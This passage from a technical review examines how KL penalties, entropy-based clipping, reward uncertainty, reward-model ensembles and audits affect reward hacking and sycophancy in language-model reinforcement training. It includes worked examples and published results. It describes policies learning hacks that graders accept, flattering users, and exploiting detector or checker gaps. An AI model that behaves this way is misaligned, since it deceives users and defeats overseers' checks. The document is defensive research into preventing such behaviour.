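| Raters choosing agreement | Reward gap | Agreement, reverse KL | Agreement, CARE-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | 14% | 1% |
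| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 54% | 97% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

When raters favour agreement by even a few points, the ordinary penalty already fails to prevent sycophancy, and loosening it makes little difference. Loosening matters most when raters are almost evenly split, where it amplifies whichever side the reward favours. If the reward slightly favours corrections, as it may on many prompts, CARE-RFT's penalty would make the model less sycophantic than the ordinary penalty would.

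Raters may often prefer agreement about as strongly as they prefer truth, so near-even splits could be common. The example also treats agreement as a single choice, but training might teach a model a flattering phrase that the reference model almost never used. The ordinary penalty would resist that change much more strongly.

### Does a stronger penalty reduce sycophancy?

No published experiment appears to have changed only the strength of the KL penalty and measured the effect on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues come closest, using DPO, where β also controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. Models trained with a low β and a high learning rate became less sycophantic than models trained with OLMo 3's usual settings. If a looser constraint caused sycophancy, we would expect the opposite, but the learning rate also changed, so the result can't be attributed to β.

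Changing the reward signal has a clearer effect. Part of OLMo 3's preference data paired answers from a large Qwen3 model, always marked as preferred, with answers from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained on newly generated pairs of this kind, the model gave in 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred.

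Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. The preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, and removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Preferring the larger model's answers was reasonable on grounds of quality, but it consistently reinforced a fault that the individual answers did not show.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting just enough from the score of answers that agree with false claims to keep agreement at its starting rate. For the 53 per cent case in the table, the deduction would be 0.12. They have not tested this exact correction in training, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that a similar deduction reduced biased feedback on poems when the highest-scoring of several samples was chosen. The correction requires a detector that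 reliably identifies agreement with false claims, and a policy trained against an imperfect one could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

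## Designs that hold confident behaviour tighter

Some researchers constrain the model most tightly where it is confident and loosen the constraint where it is unsure. They mostly want to protect exploration, because a policy that becomes certain too early stops producing the varied answers that reward training depends on. By contrast, CARE-RFT relaxes its penalty on tokens whose probability has risen, and ETR widens the clipping range for answers that score well.

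### A small penalty on confident tokens

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* that tokens in an answer serve different functions. In 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, the highest-entropy tokens were mainly words that steer the reasoning, while most of the lowest-entropy tokens were facts or the ends of words. Their method, Archer, therefore gives reward training more freedom on high-entropy tokens and keeps low-entropy tokens near the reference model.

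| Token's entropy within its answer | Clipping range | KL weight (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other four fifths | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Archer ranks tokens within each answer because average entropy varies widely between answers. With one threshold for the whole batch, as few as 4.34 per cent of the tokens in low-entropy answers would count as uncertain. The drawback is that a fifth of the tokens in every answer get looser constraints, even when the policy is almost certain of the entire answer.

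The next table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and let the ratio of new to old probability rise to 1.28, so Archer is stricter than the baseline on confident tokens and looser on uncertain ones.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
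| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3 | 68.8 | 74.6 |

The gain was smaller in programming, where Qwen3-4B scored 38.7 with GRPO and 39.8 with Archer. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that computes no update from the confident tokens. On Qwen3-4B it scored 66.0 in mathematics, keeping four fifths of Archer's advantage over GRPO.

Their ablations come closest to testing the proposal to loosen restraints on confident behaviour. They measured the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while varying only the restraint on confident tokens, except that the second row also used a range of 0.4 instead of 0.5 for uncertain tokens.

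| Restraint on confident tokens | Looser | Archer's setting | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.005 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| Clipping range of 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.6 |

When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, the model learned faster early on, but entropy then fell quickly, the model began to repeat itself, and the final score was lower. Widening the clipping range had much the same effect. This is evidence against loosening the restraint on confident tokens, but tightening it did at least as much damage, and the narrowest clipping range gave the lowest score in the table. They report one score per setting, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

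Surprisingly, even a β of 0.001 had an effect. In the earlier coding example, a penalty that small would not stop any plausible hack at the optimum. Its benefit here probably came from keeping the run stable during training, not from limiting the final policy.

### Confidence measured in the reference model

The policy's entropy changes during training, so a rule based on it partly responds to its own effects. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, avoid this by measuring confidence in the frozen reference model:

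certainty = (maximum entropy − reference model's entropy) / maximum entropy

penalty on a token = β × certainty^k × log r

Certainty is 1 where the reference model is sure of the next token and 0 where it has no preference. The exponent k controls how quickly the penalty weakens as certainty falls. For example, if certainty is 0.87, the penalty keeps 87 per cent of its weight when k is 1 and 25 per cent when k is 10.

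They tested the rule on GPT-2, a small, old language model, which they trained to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reward training to extend this skill to eight digits. The model's errors were concentrated at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had the familiar length. The reference model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so the weighted penalty restrained the policy less there and made it easier to change its choice. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice kept falling back towards its starting value. The weighted penalty did significantly better over a wide range of exponents.

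Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not deal with an overconfident reference model. If the reference model is confident in a wrong answer, the full penalty applies when training moves the new model away from that answer.

### Why opposite rules can both report gains

CARE-RFT measures how far a token's probability has moved from the reference, while Archer measures the policy's current uncertainty at that position. They treat a new token similarly while the policy is still uncertain about it, but differently once the policy has become confident in it. The table shows the extra pull on a token, before weighting by β, for a choice between two options. It assumes Archer treats an even or 30–70 split as uncertain and a 99–1 split as confident, and it sets Vassoyan and colleagues' exponent to 1.

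| Probability in reference and policy | Ordinary reverse KL | CARE-RFT | Archer | Reference certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, then 0.3 | 5.70 | 0.023 | 0 | 5.64 |
| 0.001, then 0.99 | 6.90 | 0.023 | 6.90 | 6.82 |
| 0.3, then 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.020 | 1.19 | 0.14 |

Archer applies the full penalty to the token whose probability has gone from 0.001 to 0.99, while CARE-RFT applies almost none. These opposite rules may still have had similar effects in practice, because the published runs used very different weights. The pull is 0.0009 at CARE-RFT's β of 0.04 and 0.0069 at Archer's β of 0.001. If Archer's code used the common GRPO version of the penalty, which limits the pull to β, its pull would be at most 0.001, nearly the same as CARE-RFT's.

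The baselines explain much of the rest. Li and colleagues improved on a uniform penalty of 0.04 by weakening it, while Liu and colleagues improved on training with no penalty by adding a small one. Both results are consistent with an intermediate penalty working better than either extreme. CARE-RFT's advantage over penalty-free training was in calibration, not mathematics, and the Archer experiments did not measure calibration.

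The starting models differed too. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, an earlier paper, which argues that developers can safely drop the penalty mainly when they start from base models without extensive supervised training. Archer's starting models had already learned to write long solutions, so training could damage more of what they had learned. No one appears to have run both rules on the same model with penalties of equal strength, so we can't tell from the published gains which measure of confidence is the better guide.

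### The few tokens that drive entropy down

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied how policies become certain in the first place. They trained 11 base models on mathematics and code without a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. A simple curve fitted the relationship:

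performance = b − a × e^entropy

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted their final scores to within about 2 percentage points.

To find out which tokens cause the fall, Cui and colleagues derived a score for each one:

covariance score = (token's log-probability − batch average) × (token's advantage − batch average)

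A positive score means the update tends to reduce entropy. Raising the probability of an already likely token concentrates the distribution further, while raising that of a rare token spreads it out. A small share of tokens had extremely high scores, so restraining only those tokens might keep the policy exploring.

Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly selects some of the tokens with scores between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. It removes only 0.02 per cent of all tokens. Their second, KL-Cov, adds a penalty when the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens move away from those of the policy that generated the answers. It applies this penalty to 0.2 per cent of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 per cent for the 32-billion one. Neither method limits total drift from the reference model, and clipping doesn't either.

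| Average over seven benchmarks | GRPO | GRPO, wider upper clip | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

On the larger model, KL-Cov helped mainly on hard problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 21.8 to 36.8, while its score on the easier MATH-500 barely changed. An ordinary KL penalty towards the reference also kept entropy stable but lowered performance.

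The formula mostly selects rare tokens in wrong answers, rather than the confident, highly rewarded tokens these methods seem to restrain. A rare token in a wrong answer gets a positive score because both brackets are negative. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured an entropy of 0.37 before training in the model it used, which corresponds to an average log-probability of −0.37. With that average, if two answers in eight are right and the average advantage is zero, a token with probability 0.99 in a right answer scores 0.62, while a token with probability 0.01 in a wrong answer scores 2.4.

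Log-probability is never above zero, so even a fully certain token in the only right answer of eight would score at most 0.98, just under Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.2 per cent of tokens averaged 3.1. Confident tokens could reach that score only if average entropy were at least 1.17. KL-Cov therefore probably acts mostly on unusual tokens in failed answers, slowing their suppression. This may preserve exploration well, but it does little to hold confident behaviour in place.

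### Changing the pressure on right and wrong answers

Another way to limit overconfidence is to change the reward signal and leave the restraint alone. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, the paper that found some wrong answers growing more probable under an accurate checker, proposes a method called ACE. It multiplies the negative advantage of each wrong answer by:

1 + log(1 + e^c)

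Here c is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the whole answer and the reference model's. The more likely a wrong answer has become, the larger its penalty, which is multiplied by 1.05 when c is −3, 1.69 when c is 0 and 3.13 when c is 2. Right answers keep their ordinary advantage.

The table gives pass@32 on MATH-500, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. The scores for trained models are averages over five runs.

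| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

ACE raised accuracy on a single attempt by only about one point. It mainly restored the variety that GRPO had removed, though on Llama it restored less than half. At every checkpoint, a smaller share of wrong answers had become more likely under ACE than under GRPO.

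ACE's gains may come largely from penalizing all wrong answers about 70 per cent more, rather than from singling out overconfident ones. In practice the method divides c by the answer's length, which keeps c small. If a 500-token answer has become e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely, c is only 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.72, compared with 1.69 for an answer whose probability has not changed. A variant that adds nothing when c is zero or below still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 to 93.1, so targeting overconfident errors probably accounts for part of the gain. A run that multiplied every wrong answer's penalty by 1.69 would show how much.

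Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, focus on the variety of right answers. Under the ordinary penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer to a question by the same factor. If two right answers start at 10 and 1 per cent and the factor is 5, they end at 50 and 5 per cent. The common solution gains 40 points and the rare one gains 4, so samples increasingly show the common one. Their method adds a term to the advantage:

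right answer: advantage − γ₁ × log(answer's probability)

wrong answer: advantage + γ₂ × log(answer's probability)

On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, they set γ₁ to 0.03 and γ₂ to 0.01. A right answer with a log-probability of −30 gets a bonus of 0.9, and one with −10 gets 0.3. Wrong answers with the same log-probabilities lose an extra 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The formula as written also favours longer right answers, since each additional token lowers the log-probability.

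In mathematics, differential smoothing raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. In a test with up to 8,192 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO ended 3.8 points below the untrained model, while differential smoothing ended 1.6 points above it.

ACE increases the penalty on wrong answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model, while differential smoothing increases it on those that are unlikely under the current model. Both improved on GRPO, which suggests that researchers haven't yet identified which wrong answers are harmful.

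### Is entropy a good guide?

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) provide the strongest evidence against using entropy as a guide. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms, including GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The algorithms that kept more entropy did not consistently produce more accurate models. One of the six, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71 per cent of MATH500 problems.

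KL-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, 35.7 compared with GRPO's 31.7, but at 3 billion it came fifth of the six methods. Clip-Cov was best at 3 billion, but its 7-billion run collapsed, with accuracy on MATH500 falling from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Once nearly every answer fails, the rewards within a group don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from, and Clip-Cov has no mechanism for recovering.

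Yu and colleagues trained each model once, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem on either moves the average by 0.7 points. The rankings could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports better results with Clip-Cov. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two, and Clip-Cov stabilised it in the fifth. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the level of entropy they set and performance, even though their methods raised both.

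Whether more entropy helps may depend on the task. Gai and colleagues added a general entropy bonus to GRPO and compared its effect on pass@8 with the number of different correct solutions per problem.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

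Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because when a problem has only one or two solutions, most of the extra variety is mistakes.

Entropy also depends on settings unrelated to correctness. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that changing the clipping limits raised or lowered a model's entropy even when the rewards carried no information about the answers. A policy can therefore become confident without having learned anything.

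Within a trained model, though, low entropy is a sign that the checker will accept an answer. Yu and colleagues compared accepted and rejected answers to the same questions in 12 models. The rejected answers had higher average entropy in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. If the checker accepts a hack, low entropy would be a sign of the hack too.

### Would these designs restrain a hack?

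None of these papers measured reward hacking. Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and code "to avoid reward hacking", and Liu and colleagues discarded programming problems with fewer than five test cases because wrong programs pass small test sets more easily. Gai and colleagues prove that their method improves both accuracy and variety, but the proof assumes that the rewards are correct. Checkable rewards can still be hacked. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

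The formulas still allow a prediction for a case where a checker always accepts a hack and one token decides between the hack and honest work. Vassoyan and colleagues' rule would protect best against a hack that the reference model almost never uses. If the reference model chooses the hack with probability one in a million and otherwise chooses the honest option, certainty is 0.99998 and the penalty keeps nearly its full strength. With β at 0.04, the best policy in the earlier coding example would again use the hack about 0.2 per cent of the time. The rule would suppress an equally rare useful discovery just as strongly.

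This design would do much less against sycophancy. If the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time, its certainty is only 0.12. A reward gap of 0.004 would then be enough to raise agreement to 50 per cent, compared with 0.034 under the ordinary penalty.

While the hack is very rare, the policy gives the honest option nearly all the probability, so entropy is low and Archer applies its tighter limits. Once the choice becomes uncertain, Archer drops the penalty and widens the clipping range, and the hack's probability could rise from 10 to 50 per cent in four full steps instead of nine. The tighter limits return after the hack has become the confident choice. They would then slow any later attempt to train the hack away, because clipping restricts decreases in probability as well as increases.

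Clip-Cov and KL-Cov would mostly leave an established hack unconstrained, because confident tokens get low covariance scores. The score is close to zero if the hack's advantage is close to the batch average, as it is when all eight answers pass.

ACE is meant to correct overconfident mistakes, but it can act only on answers that the checker rejects. If seven answers in a group use the hack and one honest attempt fails, the honest attempt's advantage is −2.65. If the attempt's probability had not changed, ACE would multiply that by 1.69, making it −4.48 and penalising the honest attempt more heavily.

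Differential smoothing would help a new hack but hinder an established one. At γ₁ = 0.03, a hack with a probability of one in a million gets a bonus of 0.41 when it first passes the checker. If its probability later reaches 99 per cent, its bonus is almost zero, while an honest answer at 1 per cent that also passes gets 0.14. The honest answer keeps that bonus even when every answer passes and GRPO's ordinary advantage is zero, so training would keep pushing its probability back up. Training would do the same for any other rare hack that the checker accepts.

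## Designs that follow the reliability of the reward

A hack that the grader always accepts earns high scores, and the model becomes confident in it, so rules based on confidence or advantage treat it as a success. A developer could instead estimate how reliable each score is and give the proxy reward more influence only where it is reliable. Most published methods do this by lowering doubtful rewards and leaving the KL penalty unchanged. Lowering rewards is closely related to strengthening the penalty, because the best policy under the ordinary penalty depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty's coefficient, β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

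### Lowering a doubtful score

A reward model can be unreliable because its training data included too few answers like the one being scored (epistemic uncertainty) or because the people who labelled that data disagreed (aleatoric uncertainty). An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, which doesn't show either kind of uncertainty.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, add a second output, so that their reward model, PURM, predicts both a mean score and a spread for each answer. Training then uses:

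reward = mean score − λ × uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the average overlap between the answer's score distribution and those of other recent answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. With λ at 10, a 3-billion-parameter policy reached a peak win rate of 54.7 per cent against GPT-4o, as judged by a smaller OpenAI model. With an ordinary reward model, the peak was 49.1 per cent. The deduction also delayed the decline, with the peak at step 960 instead of 640. With λ at 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

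Overlap is an odd measure of doubt, because an unusually high score counts as more certain. Suppose recent answers have a mean score of 0 and a spread of 1. Another typical answer overlaps with them completely and loses 10 points. An answer with the same spread but a mean of 4 has an overlap of only 0.14 and loses 1.4 points, so after the deductions its lead grows from 4 points to 12.6. This is worrying in a defence against inflated scores, although overlap still worked better than the spread alone in the policy-training runs.

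Sun and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the preference labels and retrained the reward model each time. The model's uncertainty rose until about half the labels were wrong, then fell, because most labels now agreed on the wrong preference. The uncertainty estimate therefore detects conflicting labels, but the reward model becomes confident when the labels are consistently wrong.

A good uncertainty estimate would make a looser penalty much safer. In the earlier coding example, the hack scored 0.3 more than honest work. Deducting 0.3 from the hack's score for uncertainty would remove that lead, and the hack would not spread even under CARE-RFT's capped penalty. Deducting 0.2 would leave a lead of 0.1. The hack's share would then exceed 99 per cent under the capped penalty but stay near one in 80,000 under the ordinary one. With a capped penalty, the deduction therefore has to cancel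 almost all of the error in the score.

### Discounting for two kinds of uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the expected reward instead of subtracting from it. The method, UARD, scores each possible action as:

score = expected value / (1 + λ × (½ × model disagreement + ½ × annotator disagreement))

Model disagreement is the spread among five estimates of the action's value, and annotator disagreement is the spread among three simulated human ratings. If both spreads are 1 and λ is 2, a value of 4 falls to 1.33.

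Singha tested UARD on grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. In the grid worlds, an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points without lingering on "trap" squares, which gave 4 points but worked against the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard learning algorithm visited traps 4,289.5 times on average in the last 100 episodes, while UARD visited them 274 times, or 93.6 per cent less often. On a smaller grid, measuring uncertainty without acting on it hardly helped.

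| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

These results depend heavily on how Singha built the annotators. One gave stable, cautious ratings, another consistently found the traps mildly appealing, and the third rated them erratically, so the annotators disagreed about the traps by design. If all three had liked the traps equally, the annotator term would have been zero for the traps. Singha states the assumption that the size of a reward error is limited by some increasing function of the uncertainty, which fails when an error is confident and shared.

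### Pooling several reward models

An older approach trains several reward models and combines their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores. The table shows each rule applied to an answer that one of five models rates poorly and to an answer that all five overrate.

| Rule | Scores 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | Scores 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
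|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 | 8 |
| Worst case (lowest score) | 2 | 8 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 3.9 | 8 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

pooled reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

A large β gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. For the first set of scores above, the result is 6.5 at a β of 10, 3.6 at 1 and 2.1 at 0.04. If β is also the KL weight, as Hahami and colleagues suggest for simplicity, a developer who loosens the penalty automatically becomes more cautious about disputed rewards. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β). That approximation fails badly for scores like these when β is small. At 0.04 it gives −83, far below the lowest score any model assigned.

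Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a large gold reward model in place of people, and reversed 25 per cent of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. When several reward models were combined by the worst-case or variance-penalized rule, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered performance. This is direct evidence that a more reliable reward can permit a looser restraint. However, the wrong labels were random, and pooling reward models handles that kind of error best.

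Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. When they used a single reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90 per cent with five from separate pretraining runs.

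Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they left out numbers, because short, vague summaries contain fewer errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. Reward training moves the policy far from that data, so disagreement is least informative about the behaviour on which CARE-RFT relaxes its penalty most.

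*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward for answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting model's answers. Because it relies on this distance rather than on disagreement between reward models, it can catch an error that they all share. But it also discourages useful discoveries, as the ordinary KL penalty does.

### Giving unreliable advantages less weight

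In GRPO, one bad score can distort the training signal for a whole group of answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A long answer full of buzzwords scored 20, while a good, short answer scored 8. The group average was 9, so the long answer got an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. Their method has the reward model predict a range for each score and reduces the advantage where the range is wide. They calibrate the ranges on held-out data, but the guarantee for these ranges depends on new answers resembling that data, and they gradually resemble it less as the language model is trained on the reward.

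Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one ordinary reward model. For each answer, they calculate how much its final layer would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage, and so reverse the direction of training. They then multiply the advantage by:

1 − (allowed change / change needed to flip the sign)

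If the change needed is twice the allowed change, the advantage is halved. If it is half the allowed change, the advantage is multiplied by −1, which reverses the direction of the training update.

The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensemble had three smaller reward models and used the variance penalty.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Ono and colleagues' method |
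|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |

The method helped the weaker model but not the stronger one, and the ensemble did worse than ordinary training for both models. With β at 0.001, true quality collapsed even under the new method. In these runs, therefore, weighting rewards by their reliability did not remove the need for the KL penalty.

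### Why agreement is weak evidence

Several graders that agree provide strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes a panel is worth is:

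effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not have raised that number above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. People also disagreed about many of these items, but shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

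These judges came from different developers. Reward models tuned from one base model on the same set of preferences have more in common, so their agreement is probably even weaker evidence that they are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a policy trained against several evaluators improved at first, but its accuracy on GSM8K then fell while the pooled reward kept rising.

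Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone are not enough to detect an error that every judge shares. For example, if every judge overrates a confident tone by one point, the scores and the disagreement among them are the same as if the tone really were worth one point. The argument is similar to the earlier proof about training records.

Pooling judges' scores still helps somewhat. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, five judges together overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less than single judges did, and chose slightly better answers. Combining the scores in more elaborate ways did not lead to measurably better choices than simply averaging them.

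### What an independent check adds

Breaking this tie requires information that the training graders lack. For code, hidden tests that aren't used for reward can provide it, because a program that exploits a gap in the visible tests may fail them. They help less if the same person or model wrote both sets and overlooked the same case. A human auditor who reads the code may find a flaw even if no one thought to test for it.

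A second learned judge is a weaker check. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge must have been unreliable on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

The check also must not be part of the reward, or the policy can learn to exploit the check's gaps too. OpenAI did not keep the two separate in the GPT-4o update, when it used users' approval both as a reward and to test the result.

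### Auditing before loosening

A developer could combine an independent check with a CARE-RFT-style penalty. The ordinary penalty would apply by default. Periodically, the developer would collect answers to which the policy assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does, audit a random sample of them, and cap the penalty only on the types of task where the audit found few hacks. This combination is not an established method. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also uses audits, but for *selective control*, which changes the training update itself.

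Suppose 3 per cent of 1,000 such answers are hacks. An audit of 100 different answers, chosen at random, would find three hacks on average and has about a 4 per cent chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be reasonable evidence that hacks make up less than about 3 per cent of the answers, but it could not show that there are no hacks. If only 10 of the 1,000 were hacks, an audit of 100 would miss them all about 35 per cent of the time, and an audit of 300 would miss them all about 3 per cent of the time.

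The sample should be random, because choosing only answers on which reward models disagree would miss the hacks that every model scores highly. Choosing by disagreement would save effort if disagreement revealed hacks. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which selecting training examples by disagreement did no better than random selection.

Whether 3 per cent is low enough depends on how much harm a hack does. In the earlier coding example, loosening was beneficial on average if fewer than 30 per cent of the behaviours were hacks, so an audit that finds three hacks in 100 behaviours supports loosening. If each hack instead did 10 points of damage and a discovery still gained 0.3, the limit would fall to 2.9 per cent, and even an audit that found no hacks in 100 behaviours would barely meet it.

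The kinds of hacks the auditor finds matter as much as how many there are. If all three use the same trick, the developer can repair the checker and probably remove most of the other 27. If the three are unrelated, the rest remain hidden. The developer could also give confirmed hacks to a method such as ACE, which otherwise acts only on answers that the checker rejects.

Auditors can also miss hacks. If they recognise only half the hacks they see, the expected number of finds drops to 1.5 and the chance that the audit finds none rises to about 22 per cent. Missed hacks are a particular risk when training has made the answers persuasive.

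An audit result also goes out of date. If hacks make up 3 per cent of all the policy's answers and spread at the rate in the earlier simple model, they would reach 30 per cent after about 66 updates. A developer who loosened the penalty after one good audit would need to repeat the audit well before then, and restore the penalty if the share of hacks had grown.
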